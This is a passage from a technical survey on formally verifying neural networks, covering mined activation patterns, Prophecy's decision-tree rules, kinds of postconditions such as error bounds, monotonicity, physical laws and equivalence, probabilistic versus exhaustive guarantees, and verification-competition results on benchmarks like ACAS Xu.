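A lower threshold puts more units on the lists, so fewer images match. At a threshold of 0.99, 84% of the unseen images of a 1 match the pattern, and the verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every input in the region "1". The pixel neighbourhoods, by contrast, contained no unseen images.

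The 84% applies only to the digit 1, which has the highest share of the ten, though people sometimes quote it for the whole collection. The share is 71% for the digit 8 and 78% for all ten digits together. Not every pattern has a proof. For the digit 9, the verifier found an input that follows the pattern but gets the label "4".

Geng and colleagues also combine patterns with pixel distance. They took seven digit images for which earlier tools had found a counterexample within 0.05. When they excluded all inputs that do not follow the pattern, they could prove six of the seven robust at a radius of 0.3. The network is no safer, because an attacker can still use the excluded inputs.

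### Fewer units, larger regions

A mined pattern usually fixes more units than the proof needs. Geng and colleagues (2024) remove the extra units. They start with a pattern that a verifier has proved, drop one unit and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, they leave the unit out, and otherwise they put it back. After they have tried every unit once, the pattern is minimal, meaning that the proof would fail if they dropped any remaining unit. It isn't necessarily the smallest possible pattern, because trying the units in a different order might have left fewer.

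| Digit | Units before | Units after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.51% | 98.78% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.11% | 98.59% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.24% | 97.45% |

(The starting pattern for the digit 1 covers less than the 84% of 2022, although the network and the threshold are the same, so these percentages seem to depend on details of the set-up.)

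The method calls the verifier once per unit, or more than 700 times per digit. A faster version drops random groups of units. It needs about 30 calls and covers around 93% of the test images.

The regions look more complete on test images than they are. In one slice of the aircraft problem, pixel-style neighbourhoods of three points cover 4.23% of the "weak left" region, while a pattern mined from the same points covers 10.61%. A pattern mined from the whole region covers 26.36%. Dropping surplus units raises this to 32.43%, which still leaves about two thirds of the region without a proof.

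### Rules from a decision tree

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that mines shorter rules. The user chooses a layer and a postcondition, such as "the network correctly answers 5". The tool records the layer's values for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict from those values whether the postcondition holds. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions such as "unit 2 is at most 5.02". The tool keeps a path as a rule only if all the training inputs that follow it have the same outcome.

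To prove a rule, Prophecy first draws a box around the training images that follow it. The box limits each pixel, and each unit in the layer, to the range of values it takes in those images. If Marabou cannot prove the rule in this box, Prophecy fixes the layer's values to those of one image. If that fails too, Prophecy also fixes the pixels, which leaves a single image and a proof that is bound to succeed. A rule reported as "proved" may therefore have been proved for a large region or for only one image.

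The rule for the digit 5 needed no shrinking, and its proof took 15 seconds. For the digit 2 rule, Marabou proved in 20 minutes only that images in the box do not get a label from 4 to 9, and it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

| Region | Unseen images of the digit that it contains | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel neighbourhoods of radius 0.2 | 0% | Fails for at least some images |
| Pattern for 1 (2022) | 84% | Complete |
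| Minimal patterns for 0, 1 and 4 (2024) | 97% to 99% | Complete |
| Prophecy's rule for 5 | At most 78% | Complete within the box |
| Prophecy's rule for 2 | At most 18% | Excludes six of the nine wrong labels |

The Prophecy figures are upper limits on the proof's coverage because they count the images that follow the rule. An unseen image can follow the rule and still have a pixel outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

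Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large network that matches images with captions. They looked for a rule that predicts when CLIP tells cars from trucks correctly. The rule did no better than guessing on new images, although they think the result shows potential. Of the answers that the rule marked as correct, 67% were correct. Their percentages imply that CLIP got 100 of the new images right and 49 wrong, so 67% of all its answers were correct too.

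Verifying patterns is also not yet possible for large networks. In 2024, Geng and colleagues mined patterns from the last layers of VGG-19, an older image classifier, but could not verify them.

### The circularity objection

As the example of leads and collars suggested, a mined region describes what the network does, but a specification should describe what it ought to do. In an extreme case, the precondition could be "the score for 5 is the highest" and the postcondition "the network answers 5". The region would then contain every image that the network labels "5", and the proof would be trivial, but the property would hold for any network.

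Prophecy's proved rule for the digit 5 comes close to this. It uses a layer with ten units, one for each digit, which appears to hold the network's final scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6, the score for 9 to be at most 2,664, and every other score to be below 1,800. These bounds already put 5 ahead of every digit except 9, so the verifier only had to check that 5 also scores higher than 9.

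High coverage is weak evidence that a mined region is a good specification. The proved region for the digit 0 has 98.78% coverage, but it contains only inputs that the network labels "0", so its coverage cannot exceed the network's test accuracy on zeros.

Given the chicken-and-egg problem, Geng and colleagues consider the trained model the most promising source for the right region. The region also depends on people, who labelled the images from which each pattern is mined, as well as the test images. At a threshold of 0.99, there are 7,839 matches between test images and the ten patterns, and in only 24 of them does the image's label differ from the pattern's. Geng and colleagues show several mismatches of this kind and argue that the label is wrong and the network right. Gopinath and colleagues claim less for their rules, which they call "likely specifications".

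This answer is reasonable when the network makes isolated mistakes, since labelled test images will expose many of them. But people had to look at the pictures to tell a wrong label from a mistake by the network, because the patterns alone didn't show which it was. The test images also come from the same collection as the training images, so if every dog in the collection wears a collar, they cannot reveal that a pattern responds to collars. To find this fault, someone has to collect pictures of dogs without collars and cats with them, and count how many of each follow the pattern for "dog".

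The objection matters much less when the property comes from outside the network. Suppose engineers want to prove that P implies Q for an aircraft controller. Gopinath and colleagues suggest mining a pattern from a middle layer and proving separately that P implies the pattern and that the pattern implies Q. The engineers chose P and Q, so the pattern is only a step in the proof, and any pattern works if both proofs succeed.

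Patterns also have a practical advantage over the other regions because a single run of the network shows whether a new input follows the pattern. A system can then send any input that doesn't follow it to a person. Geng and colleagues took images that VGG-19 classified correctly and made 100 adversarial versions of each. None followed the pattern for the original label. However, an altered image of a dog might still follow the pattern for "cat", and a verified pattern would then certify the wrong answer.

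## Choosing what the output must satisfy

After choosing which inputs a property covers, an engineer has to write the postcondition, which states what the output must satisfy. For a labelled photograph, the postcondition is that the network outputs the label. But the correct output isn't always available. Engineers can't label every possible database query, and when mechanics replace a bearing before it fails, nobody knows how much longer it would have lasted.

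People may still know something about the right answer, such as another way to calculate it or the fact that it can't fall when a certain input rises. A postcondition based on such knowledge rules out some wrong outputs without determining the right one, so it helps to check which useless networks would also satisfy it.

### An error bound against a reference

Sometimes engineers have a reference R that gives good answers but is too slow or bulky to use. They can then require the network to stay close to it:

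for every x in the region: |f(x) − R(x)| ≤ B

The NN4Sys benchmark does this for learned database indexes. A database keeps its records sorted by a key, such as a customer number, and a learned index is a network that predicts a record's position from its key. The database then searches up to B positions on either side of the prediction. If the error never exceeds B, the search always finds the record. With B = 100, the search covers 201 positions and takes about eight steps if each step halves the range.

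Ladner and colleagues describe the property as a collection of paired intervals. For any key in an input interval, the prediction must fall in the matching output interval. Suppose the keys from 1,000 to 1,010 occupy positions 500 to 504, and B is 20. The widest output interval that guarantees an error of at most 20 is 484 to 520, because every number in it is within 20 of both 500 and 504. Adding 20 positions at each end would give 480 to 524, which is too wide. It would allow a prediction of 480 for key 1,010, which is 24 positions away from the correct position of 504.

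An error bound is easy to interpret and comes closer to full correctness than most partial properties. But it only limits error relative to a reference, which can go out of date. If the database gains 50 records with keys below 1,000, every record with a key of 1,000 or more moves by 50 positions. The proof still holds for the old table, but a search of 20 positions either side of the predicted one may now miss the record.

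In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the reference comes from the network itself. Researchers approximated a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear formulas, each for one region of positions and headings. The property is

for every x in the region: Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

where Ax + b is the linear formula, and l and u set the margin. A proof does not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, because a network that steers into the grass could have accurate formulas too. But it does let engineers analyse the formulas and their margins instead of the network, which is much easier.

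### Monotonicity, with a worked example

NN4Sys also includes networks for cardinality estimation. Before a database runs a query, it estimates how many records will match, so that it can choose a fast way to find them. Finding the true number generally means running the query. But a search for customers aged up to 50 matches everyone that a search for customers aged up to 40 does, so its estimate should not be lower. This is monotonicity again:

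for every x and x′: if x ≥ x′, then f(x) ≥ f(x′)

When the network has several inputs, the others stay equal.

Suppose a network estimates how many thousand orders cost at most x hundred dollars, for x between 0 and 10:

f(x) = 10 · max(0, x) − 12 · max(0, x − 3) + 7 · max(0, x − 5)

Up to x = 3, only the first term is active, so the output rises by 10 per unit. Between 3 and 5, the second term is also active, and the slope is 10 − 12 = −2. Above 5, the slope is 10 − 12 + 7 = 5. The output therefore falls from 30 at x = 3 to 26 at x = 5, and these two inputs form a counterexample. A test at 0, 5 and 10 would miss the fall, because the outputs there increase from 0 to 26 to 51. Changing the 12 to 10 removes the fault, since the output stays at 30 between 3 and 5.

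Checking slopes works for any ReLU network because such a network consists of linear pieces. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) gives a method for verifying the slopes over the whole input domain. During training, the method increases the penalty for negative slopes until the network passes verification.

Monotonicity and an error bound catch different faults. If the true counts are 28 thousand at x = 3 and 29 thousand at x = 5, a network that estimates 30 and 26 thousand is within 3 thousand of the truth at both points but violates monotonicity. A network that always returns 0 is monotone, but its errors at these points are 28 and 29 thousand. NN4Sys checks both properties for its cardinality networks.

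Requiring a strictly larger output for every larger input would exclude the constant network, but also correct networks. If no customer is 41 years old, searches for ages up to 40 and up to 41 match the same number of people. According to Albarghouthi, whether to require a strict increase depends on the problem domain.

According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The same paper proves that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness in the worst case, and that the same solvers apply. One property may still take longer to check than the other on a particular network, but the result undermines the argument that robustness deserves priority because it is easier to verify.

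The direction can be wrong for some inputs, as with the patient's body temperature. Albarghouthi suggests that a model of surgical risk should never lower its estimate as the patient's age increases, and adds that he is not a physician. The rule is reasonable for adults, but surgery is generally riskier for a newborn than for a ten-year-old. To satisfy the rule at all ages, a network would have to overestimate the ten-year-old's risk or underestimate the newborn's. Limiting the precondition to adults avoids this error.

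### Ranges supplied by an expert

The Collins RUL benchmark adds a third kind of property to the robustness and monotonicity checks mentioned earlier. These "if-then" properties require a bearing's estimated remaining life to fall in an expected range when several hundred sensor readings, taken over a period of time, do:

if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every reading i, then L ≤ f(x) ≤ U

People who know the equipment can often supply such a range even if they couldn't give the exact remaining life. The property also limits how high or low the estimate can be. Monotonicity does not, because a network that adds 5,000 hours to every correct answer is still monotone.

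EASA describes the estimator's output as an input to ground maintenance. The upper limit U guards against estimates that are too high, which may leave a worn bearing in the aircraft, while the lower limit guards against estimates that are too low, which waste a good bearing. An engineer who cares mainly about safety may therefore need only U, which is easier to justify than a full range.

Even a rule that experts find obvious can be false in a corner of the input space. Suppose one of them writes:

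if vibration is above 8 mm/s, then the remaining life is at most 100 hours

The rule holds for worn bearings. But suppose a new bearing of the same type vibrates at 9 mm/s for its first 20 hours, until its surfaces wear smooth, and then lasts another 2,000 hours. A correct network would estimate that the new bearing has about 2,000 hours left, and a verifier would report this as a violation. If the engineers trusted the rule and retrained the network to satisfy it, mechanics would start throwing away new bearings.

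Experts tend to think of the cases they meet at work. A mechanic, for example, sees far more worn bearings than faulty new ones. A verifier searches the whole region, including rare inputs, so it is quite likely to find a case the expert forgot. Engineers should therefore show the counterexample to the expert before they change the network, because the mistake may be in the property. One of the ACAS Xu properties was wrong in much the same way.

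In this example, the expert could limit the rule to bearings that have run for more than 20 hours. That works only if the network receives the running time or can infer it from the readings. Otherwise a new and a worn bearing may produce identical inputs, and no network can give the correct output for both. The counterexample would then show that the engineers need another sensor or input.

Separate ranges for each reading allow meaningless inputs, such as a history in which vibration jumps between its lowest and highest values at every step. Narrower input ranges exclude most of these but cover fewer bearings. A wide output range makes the proof easier but less useful, since almost any network could satisfy "between 0 and 10,000 hours".

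Kirov, Rollini, Di Guglielmo and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, started with requirements for all inputs but verified them only around the points of the test set, which made the work feasible for existing tools. These local checks give no guarantee for a bearing unlike any in the test set. How well they represent the original requirements was left to future research.

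Another approach is to design the model to have the property by construction. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes an aircraft-engine model whose structure should, under stated conditions, keep its estimates monotone and within a fixed range. Nobody has run a solver on the model yet. The paper also notes that the end-of-life rule depends on the model's own damage estimate. If the model misses a fault, the rule can hold even when the engine is about to fail.

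### Physical laws

A law of physics needs no expert opinion and applies to inputs nobody has seen. The ml4acopf benchmark uses four physical constraints to check a network that predicts settings for an electricity grid:

- **Power balance.** At each junction, the power generated minus the power consumed equals the power that leaves through the lines.
- **Thermal limits.** No line carries more power than it can stand.
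- **Generation limits.** Each generator works within its minimum and maximum output.
- **Voltage limits.** The voltage at each junction stays within its range.

Power balance is an equation, and a network trained on examples will hardly ever satisfy an equation exactly. The benchmark therefore allows a tolerance τ. If G is the power generated at a junction, C the power consumed and F the total that leaves through the lines, the postcondition is

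|G − C − F| ≤ τ

Suppose the network sets a generator to 50 MW at a junction that consumes 30 MW, and its other settings imply that the lines carry away 12 MW and 7 MW. Then 1 MW is unaccounted for, so the property holds for τ = 2 but not for τ = 0.5. A grid engineer would have to say how large an imbalance the rest of the system can correct. The benchmark's thresholds don't indicate this, since its proposers adjusted them to make counterexamples hard to find.

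Enforcing one constraint can also violate another. Engineers could enforce the generation limits without a proof by capping the network's output at each generator's maximum. But if the network assigns 55 MW to a generator that can produce only 50, the cap leaves the grid 5 MW short, which violates the power balance.

Even perfectly balanced settings can cost too much. The grid operator wants the cheapest settings that satisfy the constraints, but a network could pass all four checks while always running the most expensive power stations. To catch this, the operator would need a separate limit on cost.

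A property of this kind can also require something impossible. Its proposers start from a pattern of demand with a known solution and then vary it, and they concede that the variation does not exactly match physical laws. Suppose a town has no generator and depends on a line that can carry 100 MW. If its normal demand is 95 MW and the precondition allows 10% more, demand can reach 104.5 MW. No settings could meet that demand without overloading the line, so a counterexample at that level would not show a flaw in the neural network.

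The power equations contain sines and cosines, which the original VNN-LIB could not express. The proposers therefore added layers to the network that calculate the violations, and the verifier checks the outputs of these layers. A mistake in the added layers could let a network that violates the property pass, so someone has to check them as carefully as the property itself.

Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, in which a network predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum. If nobody pushes the pendulum, its energy cannot increase. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, at height h above its lowest point and with angular velocity w, the energy is

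E(h, w) = mgh + ½ml²w²

where g is about 9.8 m/s². The postcondition is that E is no higher for the predicted state than for the current one. Take a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, at rest 0.2 m above its lowest point. Its energy is 1.96 joules. A prediction of h = 0.1 m and w = 1.5 radians per second has an energy of about 2.1 joules, so it must be wrong. But a network that always predicts a pendulum hanging still at its lowest point satisfies the property for every input, because that state has no energy at all.

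### Equivalence of two networks

A company may want to compress a network so that it runs on a phone, for example by rounding its weights. The original network f can then serve as the reference for the compressed network g:

for every x in the region: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ

Alberti and colleagues write this property in CAISAR's language for two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1, using δ = 0.125. Equivalence is almost as easy to state as robustness because it doesn't require knowing what the networks are for.

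Choosing δ requires some knowledge of the task. Suppose the lender's original network is f(x) = max(0, 2.03x + 1.01), and rounding turns it into g(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). For x between 0 and 1, the scores differ by at most 0.04, so the property holds with δ = 0.04. But the lender approves scores of 2 or more, and an applicant with x = 0.49 scores 2.0047 with the original network and 1.98 with the compressed one. The compressed network rejects this applicant even though the property holds. As with standard robustness, the bound guarantees the same decision only when the original score is far enough from the threshold, which here means more than 0.04 away from 2. For a classifier, the top label must lead by more than 2δ, because one score can fall while another rises.

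The company could instead require f and g to agree on the label of every input. Albarghouthi considers this highly unlikely to hold in practice, since most possible images are noise and the networks will disagree on some of them. His alternative covers only images near a finite set of known ones. For any two slightly altered versions of a known image, f's label for one must match g's label for the other.

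That version also requires robustness. If g were an exact copy of f, the pair would still fail the check wherever f gives different labels to two nearby images. An engineer who wants to check only the compression should give both networks the same altered image.

Equivalence proofs could also extend results about a simplified network to the system it replaces. Real learned indexes often consist of several networks arranged in a tree, where one network's prediction determines which network to use next. Because this switch is hard to verify, the NN4Sys benchmark uses a single larger network instead. Suppose a verifier proves that the larger network's error is at most B. This alone doesn't bound the tree's error, but if another proof shows that the two outputs always differ by at most δ, then the tree's error is at most B + δ.

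The competition also uses equivalent networks made by a tool called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A verifier can therefore prove a property of one network and time out on another that behaves identically, so a timeout is poor evidence of a fault.

The main weakness of equivalence is that it preserves the original network's mistakes. If the original fails to detect pedestrians in dark clothes, a compressed network that does detect them would fail the check. Equivalence is most useful when the owner already has good evidence that the original works well, such as years of trouble-free use.

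### Outputs that must not contradict each other

Some outputs are wrong together even if nobody knows which of them is wrong. Albarghouthi's example is a network that looks at a picture and reports which objects lie on top of which. It should never report that A is on B, B is on C and C is on A. Let s(A, B) be the network's score for "A is on B", where a positive score means yes. The property is

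for every picture: at least one of s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) is zero or negative

Power balance is the same kind of check, because it compares a network's predictions with each other. Such properties need no labels. The property about stacked objects also doesn't need a description of realistic pictures, since a cycle would be a contradiction in any picture.

The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of objects, though. Three objects allow five possible cycles: two that involve all three objects, and three that involve only two, such as "A is on B and B is on A". Ten objects allow more than 1.1 million. Instead, the network can give each object a single number for its height, and the software can report "A is on B" only when A's number is higher than B's. This rules out cycles without any proof about the network, because a cycle would require a number to be higher than itself.

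A network that never reports anything satisfies both versions, as does one that reports every stack upside down. A correct answer can also violate them. For example, people often close a cardboard box by tucking its four flaps under each other, so that each flap lies on the next all the way round. A network that described those flaps correctly would report a cycle. The rule does hold for stacks of solid blocks, which might be all a warehouse robot ever sees.

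Consistency can also apply over time. Albarghouthi mentions a camera that tracks football players, whose reported positions should not jump from one side of the pitch to the other between two frames. At 25 frames per second, a player who runs at 10 metres per second moves 0.4 metres per frame, so an engineer could limit movement between frames to slightly more than that. But if the network reports positions within the picture, correct positions would break the limit whenever the broadcast cuts to another camera.

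### Letting a second network recognise a stop sign

None of these postconditions helps with a rule like "brake when there is a stop sign ahead". The required action is clear, but the rule depends on a concept that nobody can define in pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, suggest training a second network to recognise the concept and using it inside the property. If c is the second network, which they call a specification network, the property for the driving network f is

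for every x: if c(x) = yes, then f(x) = brake

A verifier can treat c and f as parts of one larger network. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on the verifier Marabou and tested it on networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits.

The proof covers the pictures in which c detects a stop sign, which are not exactly the pictures that contain one. The table shows what happens when the car doesn't brake.

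| Is there a stop sign? | Answer of c | Property | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Violated | The verifier has found a real fault |
| No | Yes | Violated | The counterexample is a false alarm |
| Yes | No | Holds | The car drives past a stop sign |

Mistakes in the last row are the dangerous ones. If the network c always answered "no", the property would be true of every car. Anyone who relies on the proof therefore needs to know how often c misses real signs.

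Suppose c recognises 990 of 1,000 new photographs of stop signs. If the property holds for every picture, the car brakes for at least those 990. The owner could get a similar figure without a verifier by testing f on the same photographs, but the proof has two advantages. After retraining f, the owner can run the verifier again without collecting new photographs. And if a verifier also proves that c still answers "yes" after any small change to one of the photographs, the car brakes for every such altered version too.

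A proof that covers every picture is hard to get, because the car would also have to brake for any static that c mistakes for a stop sign. Xie and colleagues think it is more useful to verify only the kind of data the network will receive, which another specification network could identify. That network would also make mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 20 of the 990 recognised photographs as unrealistic, the guarantee covers only the other 970.

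The cGAN benchmark uses a second network, called a discriminator, in the postcondition. The discriminator estimates the distance to the vehicle in each generated picture and scores how real the picture looks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the property covers a small range of requested distances and requires the estimated distance to stay within a slightly larger range with the same centre.

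A postcondition that only limits the range of the estimates allows larger errors than it seems to. If the requests run from 9.5 to 10.5 metres and the estimates may run from 9.4 to 10.6, a picture requested at 9.5 metres can receive an estimate of 10.6. That is an error of 1.1 metres, although the ranges differ by only 0.1 metres at each end. A better postcondition would compare each estimate with its own request. LinearizeNN makes this possible under the old VNN-LIB by adding a connection that copies the network's inputs to its outputs.

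The property also appears to ignore the realism score, so a grey smear would pass if the discriminator estimated the right distance from it. Requiring a minimum score would help only a little, because the discriminator and the generator were trained together.

Training a separate network for every concept is a lot of work. A vision-language model such as CLIP could replace many of these networks, because it can compare any picture with a caption like "a photo of a stop sign". In 2024, Ravi Mangal and colleagues proposed using CLIP to state properties of image classifiers. They learn a mapping from the classifier's internal values to CLIP's, so the verifier can check properties involving these concepts without analysing CLIP's image network.

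The mapping makes verification easier, but it can hide the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses a stop sign, its internal values may contain no trace of one. The mapping would then detect no stop sign either, and the property would hold. CLIP also makes mistakes, as it did with cars and trucks in the Prophecy experiments.

### Who checks the second network

If people don't trust the driving network to recognise stop signs, it seems odd to trust another network to recognise them. Verifying the second network doesn't solve this, because proving that it recognises stop signs would require a definition of a stop sign.

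Xie and colleagues partly address this by advising developers who train their own specification network to use different data from the driving network's, and preferably a different design. The two networks are then less likely to share a fault. If every photograph in both training sets showed a clean sign in daylight, both networks might miss a dirty sign at dusk, and the verifier would not detect the error.

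They also suggest building public collections of specification networks and having regulators issue reference networks. Many users of a shared network would test it under different conditions and could report its mistakes. A regulator's network would give every manufacturer the same minimum standard and make a known organisation responsible for it. But it would also give manufacturers a reason to train their cars to agree with that particular network, even on the signs it misses. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping some photographs secret and testing each car on them directly.

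Using a second network is also practical because recognising a stop sign is a much smaller task than driving. People can label photographs of signs quickly and mostly agree on the answers, so they can measure the mistakes of the second network, c, with an ordinary test. The guarantee for the car then depends partly on statistics, however rigorous the proof is. If c misses 1% of real stop signs, the proof doesn't show whether the car brakes for any of them.

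## Choosing how strong a guarantee to ask for

If a proof about a car relies on a second network to recognise stop signs, its guarantee is partly statistical. Engineers can also choose a statistical guarantee deliberately. They have to decide whether the property must hold for every input or only for nearly all of them, whether any tool can state and prove it, and which version of the network the proof should cover.

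### The case for a probability

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that properties of a network's behaviour over the whole input space should be probabilistic. If D is the distribution from which inputs come, such a property has the form

for x drawn from D: the probability that x is a counterexample is at most p

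For x between 0 and 1, the output of the network max(0, 2x + 1) can exceed 2.999, so the property that it is always at most 2.999 fails. If every x in the range is equally likely, the output exceeds 2.999 with a probability of only 0.05%. The probabilistic version of the property, which allows violations with probability up to p, therefore holds for p = 0.1%.

One argument for this version is that a network may be good enough if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. This is convincing when failures do little harm. For example, if a learned database index misses its error bound once in 10,000 queries, the database can detect that the record isn't where the index predicted and run a slower search.

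Mangal and colleagues also argue that training involves chance, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. This argument is weaker, because chance in training doesn't stop a network from having a particular property throughout a region. For example, verifiers in the 2025 competition proved 139 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems and found counterexamples for the other 47. Mangal and colleagues present their position as a hypothesis and report no experiments.

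### What 3,000 samples can show

The simplest way to check a probabilistic property is to draw inputs from D, run the network on each and count the failures. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 independent inputs and see no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^3000

If p = 0.1%, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make 3,000 passes even less likely, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure give a bound of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence.

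A 0.1% bound on the failure rate may be too weak for a heavily used network. At a million uses a day, it still allows about 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes about 3 million samples without a failure, and lowering it to one every three years takes about 3 billion.

The bound can also hold when all the failures fall on one group. If one applicant in 1,000 has a foreign pension, and the network mishandles every such application and no others, the overall failure rate is 0.1%. The lender needs about 3,000 samples from that group to show that the group's failure rate is also at most 0.1%.

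The samples have to be independent, too. If 3,000 video frames come from ten drives, neighbouring frames look almost the same, so they provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent samples. Ten independent drives without a failure show only that at most 26% of drives would have one. Engineers who retrain the network after a failure need fresh samples, because the network may have learned the old ones.

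Mangal and colleagues suggest combining sampling with the kind of analysis verifiers do. If a verifier proves the property for a region containing 90% of the inputs in use, the engineers need samples only from the remaining 10%. If 3,000 of those samples all pass, the failure rate there is at most 0.1%, so the overall rate is at most 0.01%. That bound is ten times lower than 3,000 samples would give without the proof.

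Certified accuracy, such as the CIFAR-10 classifier's 66.04%, already combines proofs with sampling. With 10,000 test images, its margin of error is about 1 percentage point.

### When someone else picks the inputs

The argument for a probabilistic guarantee depends on inputs being random. An attacker who wants an output above 2.999 from the small network can submit x = 1 every time. The property then fails on all of the attacker's inputs, even though it fails on only 0.05% of random ones.

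A fault's rarity gives little protection against an attacker who can experiment. Someone who tries a million random inputs has a 63% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in a million, and attack programs search much more efficiently. After finding the fault, the attacker can use it again and tell others about it. A network that faces attackers therefore needs a property that holds for every input they can produce.

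The 2025 competition shows how much sampling can miss. SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples points throughout the region and then searches near those with the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, which Kaulen and colleagues call a "high-confidence but unsound" answer. On 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, SobolBox reported that 795 properties held. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that 433 held and found counterexamples for the other 647, and three other tools each found more than 640 counterexamples. At least 362 of SobolBox's answers were therefore almost certainly wrong, even though each region had only 30 input dimensions.

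Another tool, NNV, includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees but works better on large networks. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, NNV reported that 190 of 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200. NNV probably used its probabilistic method here, since it could not prove any properties on a benchmark with similar networks. Under one of the two scoring rules, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. Those answers might still be correct for random changes to an image, but the competition requires each property to hold for every change.

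### When the samples come from the wrong place

Sampling bounds the failure rate only for the distribution the samples came from. Suppose a network never fails on dry roads but fails on 20% of wet ones. Engineers who sample only dry roads will see no failures in 3,000 inputs. If 10% of the roads in use are wet, the true failure rate is 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% bound.

The engineers can correct the bound if they know how much the two distributions differ. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in sampling, the failure rate in use is at most k times the sampled rate. With k = 5, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. But this correction gives no bound for wet roads, because the engineers never sampled them.

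A proof that covers every input in a region holds regardless of how often each input occurs. If wet roads become more common, the proof still covers every wet-road input in the region. But the share of inputs in use that fall inside the region depends on the distribution, so engineers who use the proof have to keep measuring that share.

### Why proofs can take so long

Requiring the property to hold for every input makes the problem hard. Katz and colleagues proved, in the paper that introduced the ACAS Xu properties, that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. We can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method for finding counterexamples would also give fast solutions to thousands of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

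The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "a or b or not c", and the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that encodes such puzzles with one ReLU per clause and two per variable. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and then max(0, c − a − b) equals 1. For every other choice of 0s and 1s, it equals 0.
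2. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses. It reaches 1 only if no clause fails.
3. To rule out values such as 0.5, use the expression max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x). For x between 0 and 1, it reaches 0.5 only at 0 and 1. Let the second output be positive whenever any variable falls short of 0.5.

An input then solves the puzzle if it makes the first output at least 1 and the second zero or less. A verifier that could always quickly find such an input, or prove that none exists, would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

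The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Each ReLU can be on or off, so the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have 2^300 combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of these in large groups. In 2025, three tools settled all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, some with as many as 100 variables. Another tool, PyRAT, solved all 50 puzzles that have a solution but only 9 of the 50 that have none. A solver can stop once it finds a solution, but to prove there is none, it must rule out every combination.

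### What the tools have settled

The winner of the 2026 competition settled 94% of the problems in the regular track, but results differ widely between benchmarks. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the 2025 benchmarks, with figures from Kaulen and colleagues. Parameters are the numbers set during training, mainly the weights.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
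| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 275 | 6 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool settled all of that network's problems. However, there are only 18 of those problems, and some let only a single pixel change. The ViT benchmark also excludes easy problems, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

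An unsettled problem may also need more time. The three benchmarks in the table with unsettled problems allow 100 seconds per problem. When Katz and colleagues first tested the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 ACAS Xu problems, taking at most 116 seconds on each.

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that most research concerns simple networks that don't reflect real ones. They report that the competition's networks have a few hundred to a few million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. VGGNet16 is well above the competition's range but more than 1,000 times smaller than those language models. Dolcetti and colleagues add that a slow proof may be acceptable because engineers need to repeat it only when the network changes. This helps the maker of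 an aircraft component more than a company that updates its network every week.

When a proof times out, an engineer can often change the property instead of the network. For example, describing a camera's movement with one number instead of thousands of pixel ranges leaves the verifier much less to search. Splitting the input region and proving the most important part first also reduces the search.

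### What VNN-LIB can state

A tool can prove only properties that its user can write down for it. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the original VNN-LIB is verbose even for the properties it can express. The one-line formula for local robustness becomes a file of about 2,000 lines for a single small image, because every pixel needs its own limits. The user also has to describe a counterexample instead of the property. Someone who forgets to reverse the condition will take "no such input exists" as proof that the property holds, when it may mean that the network always violates it.

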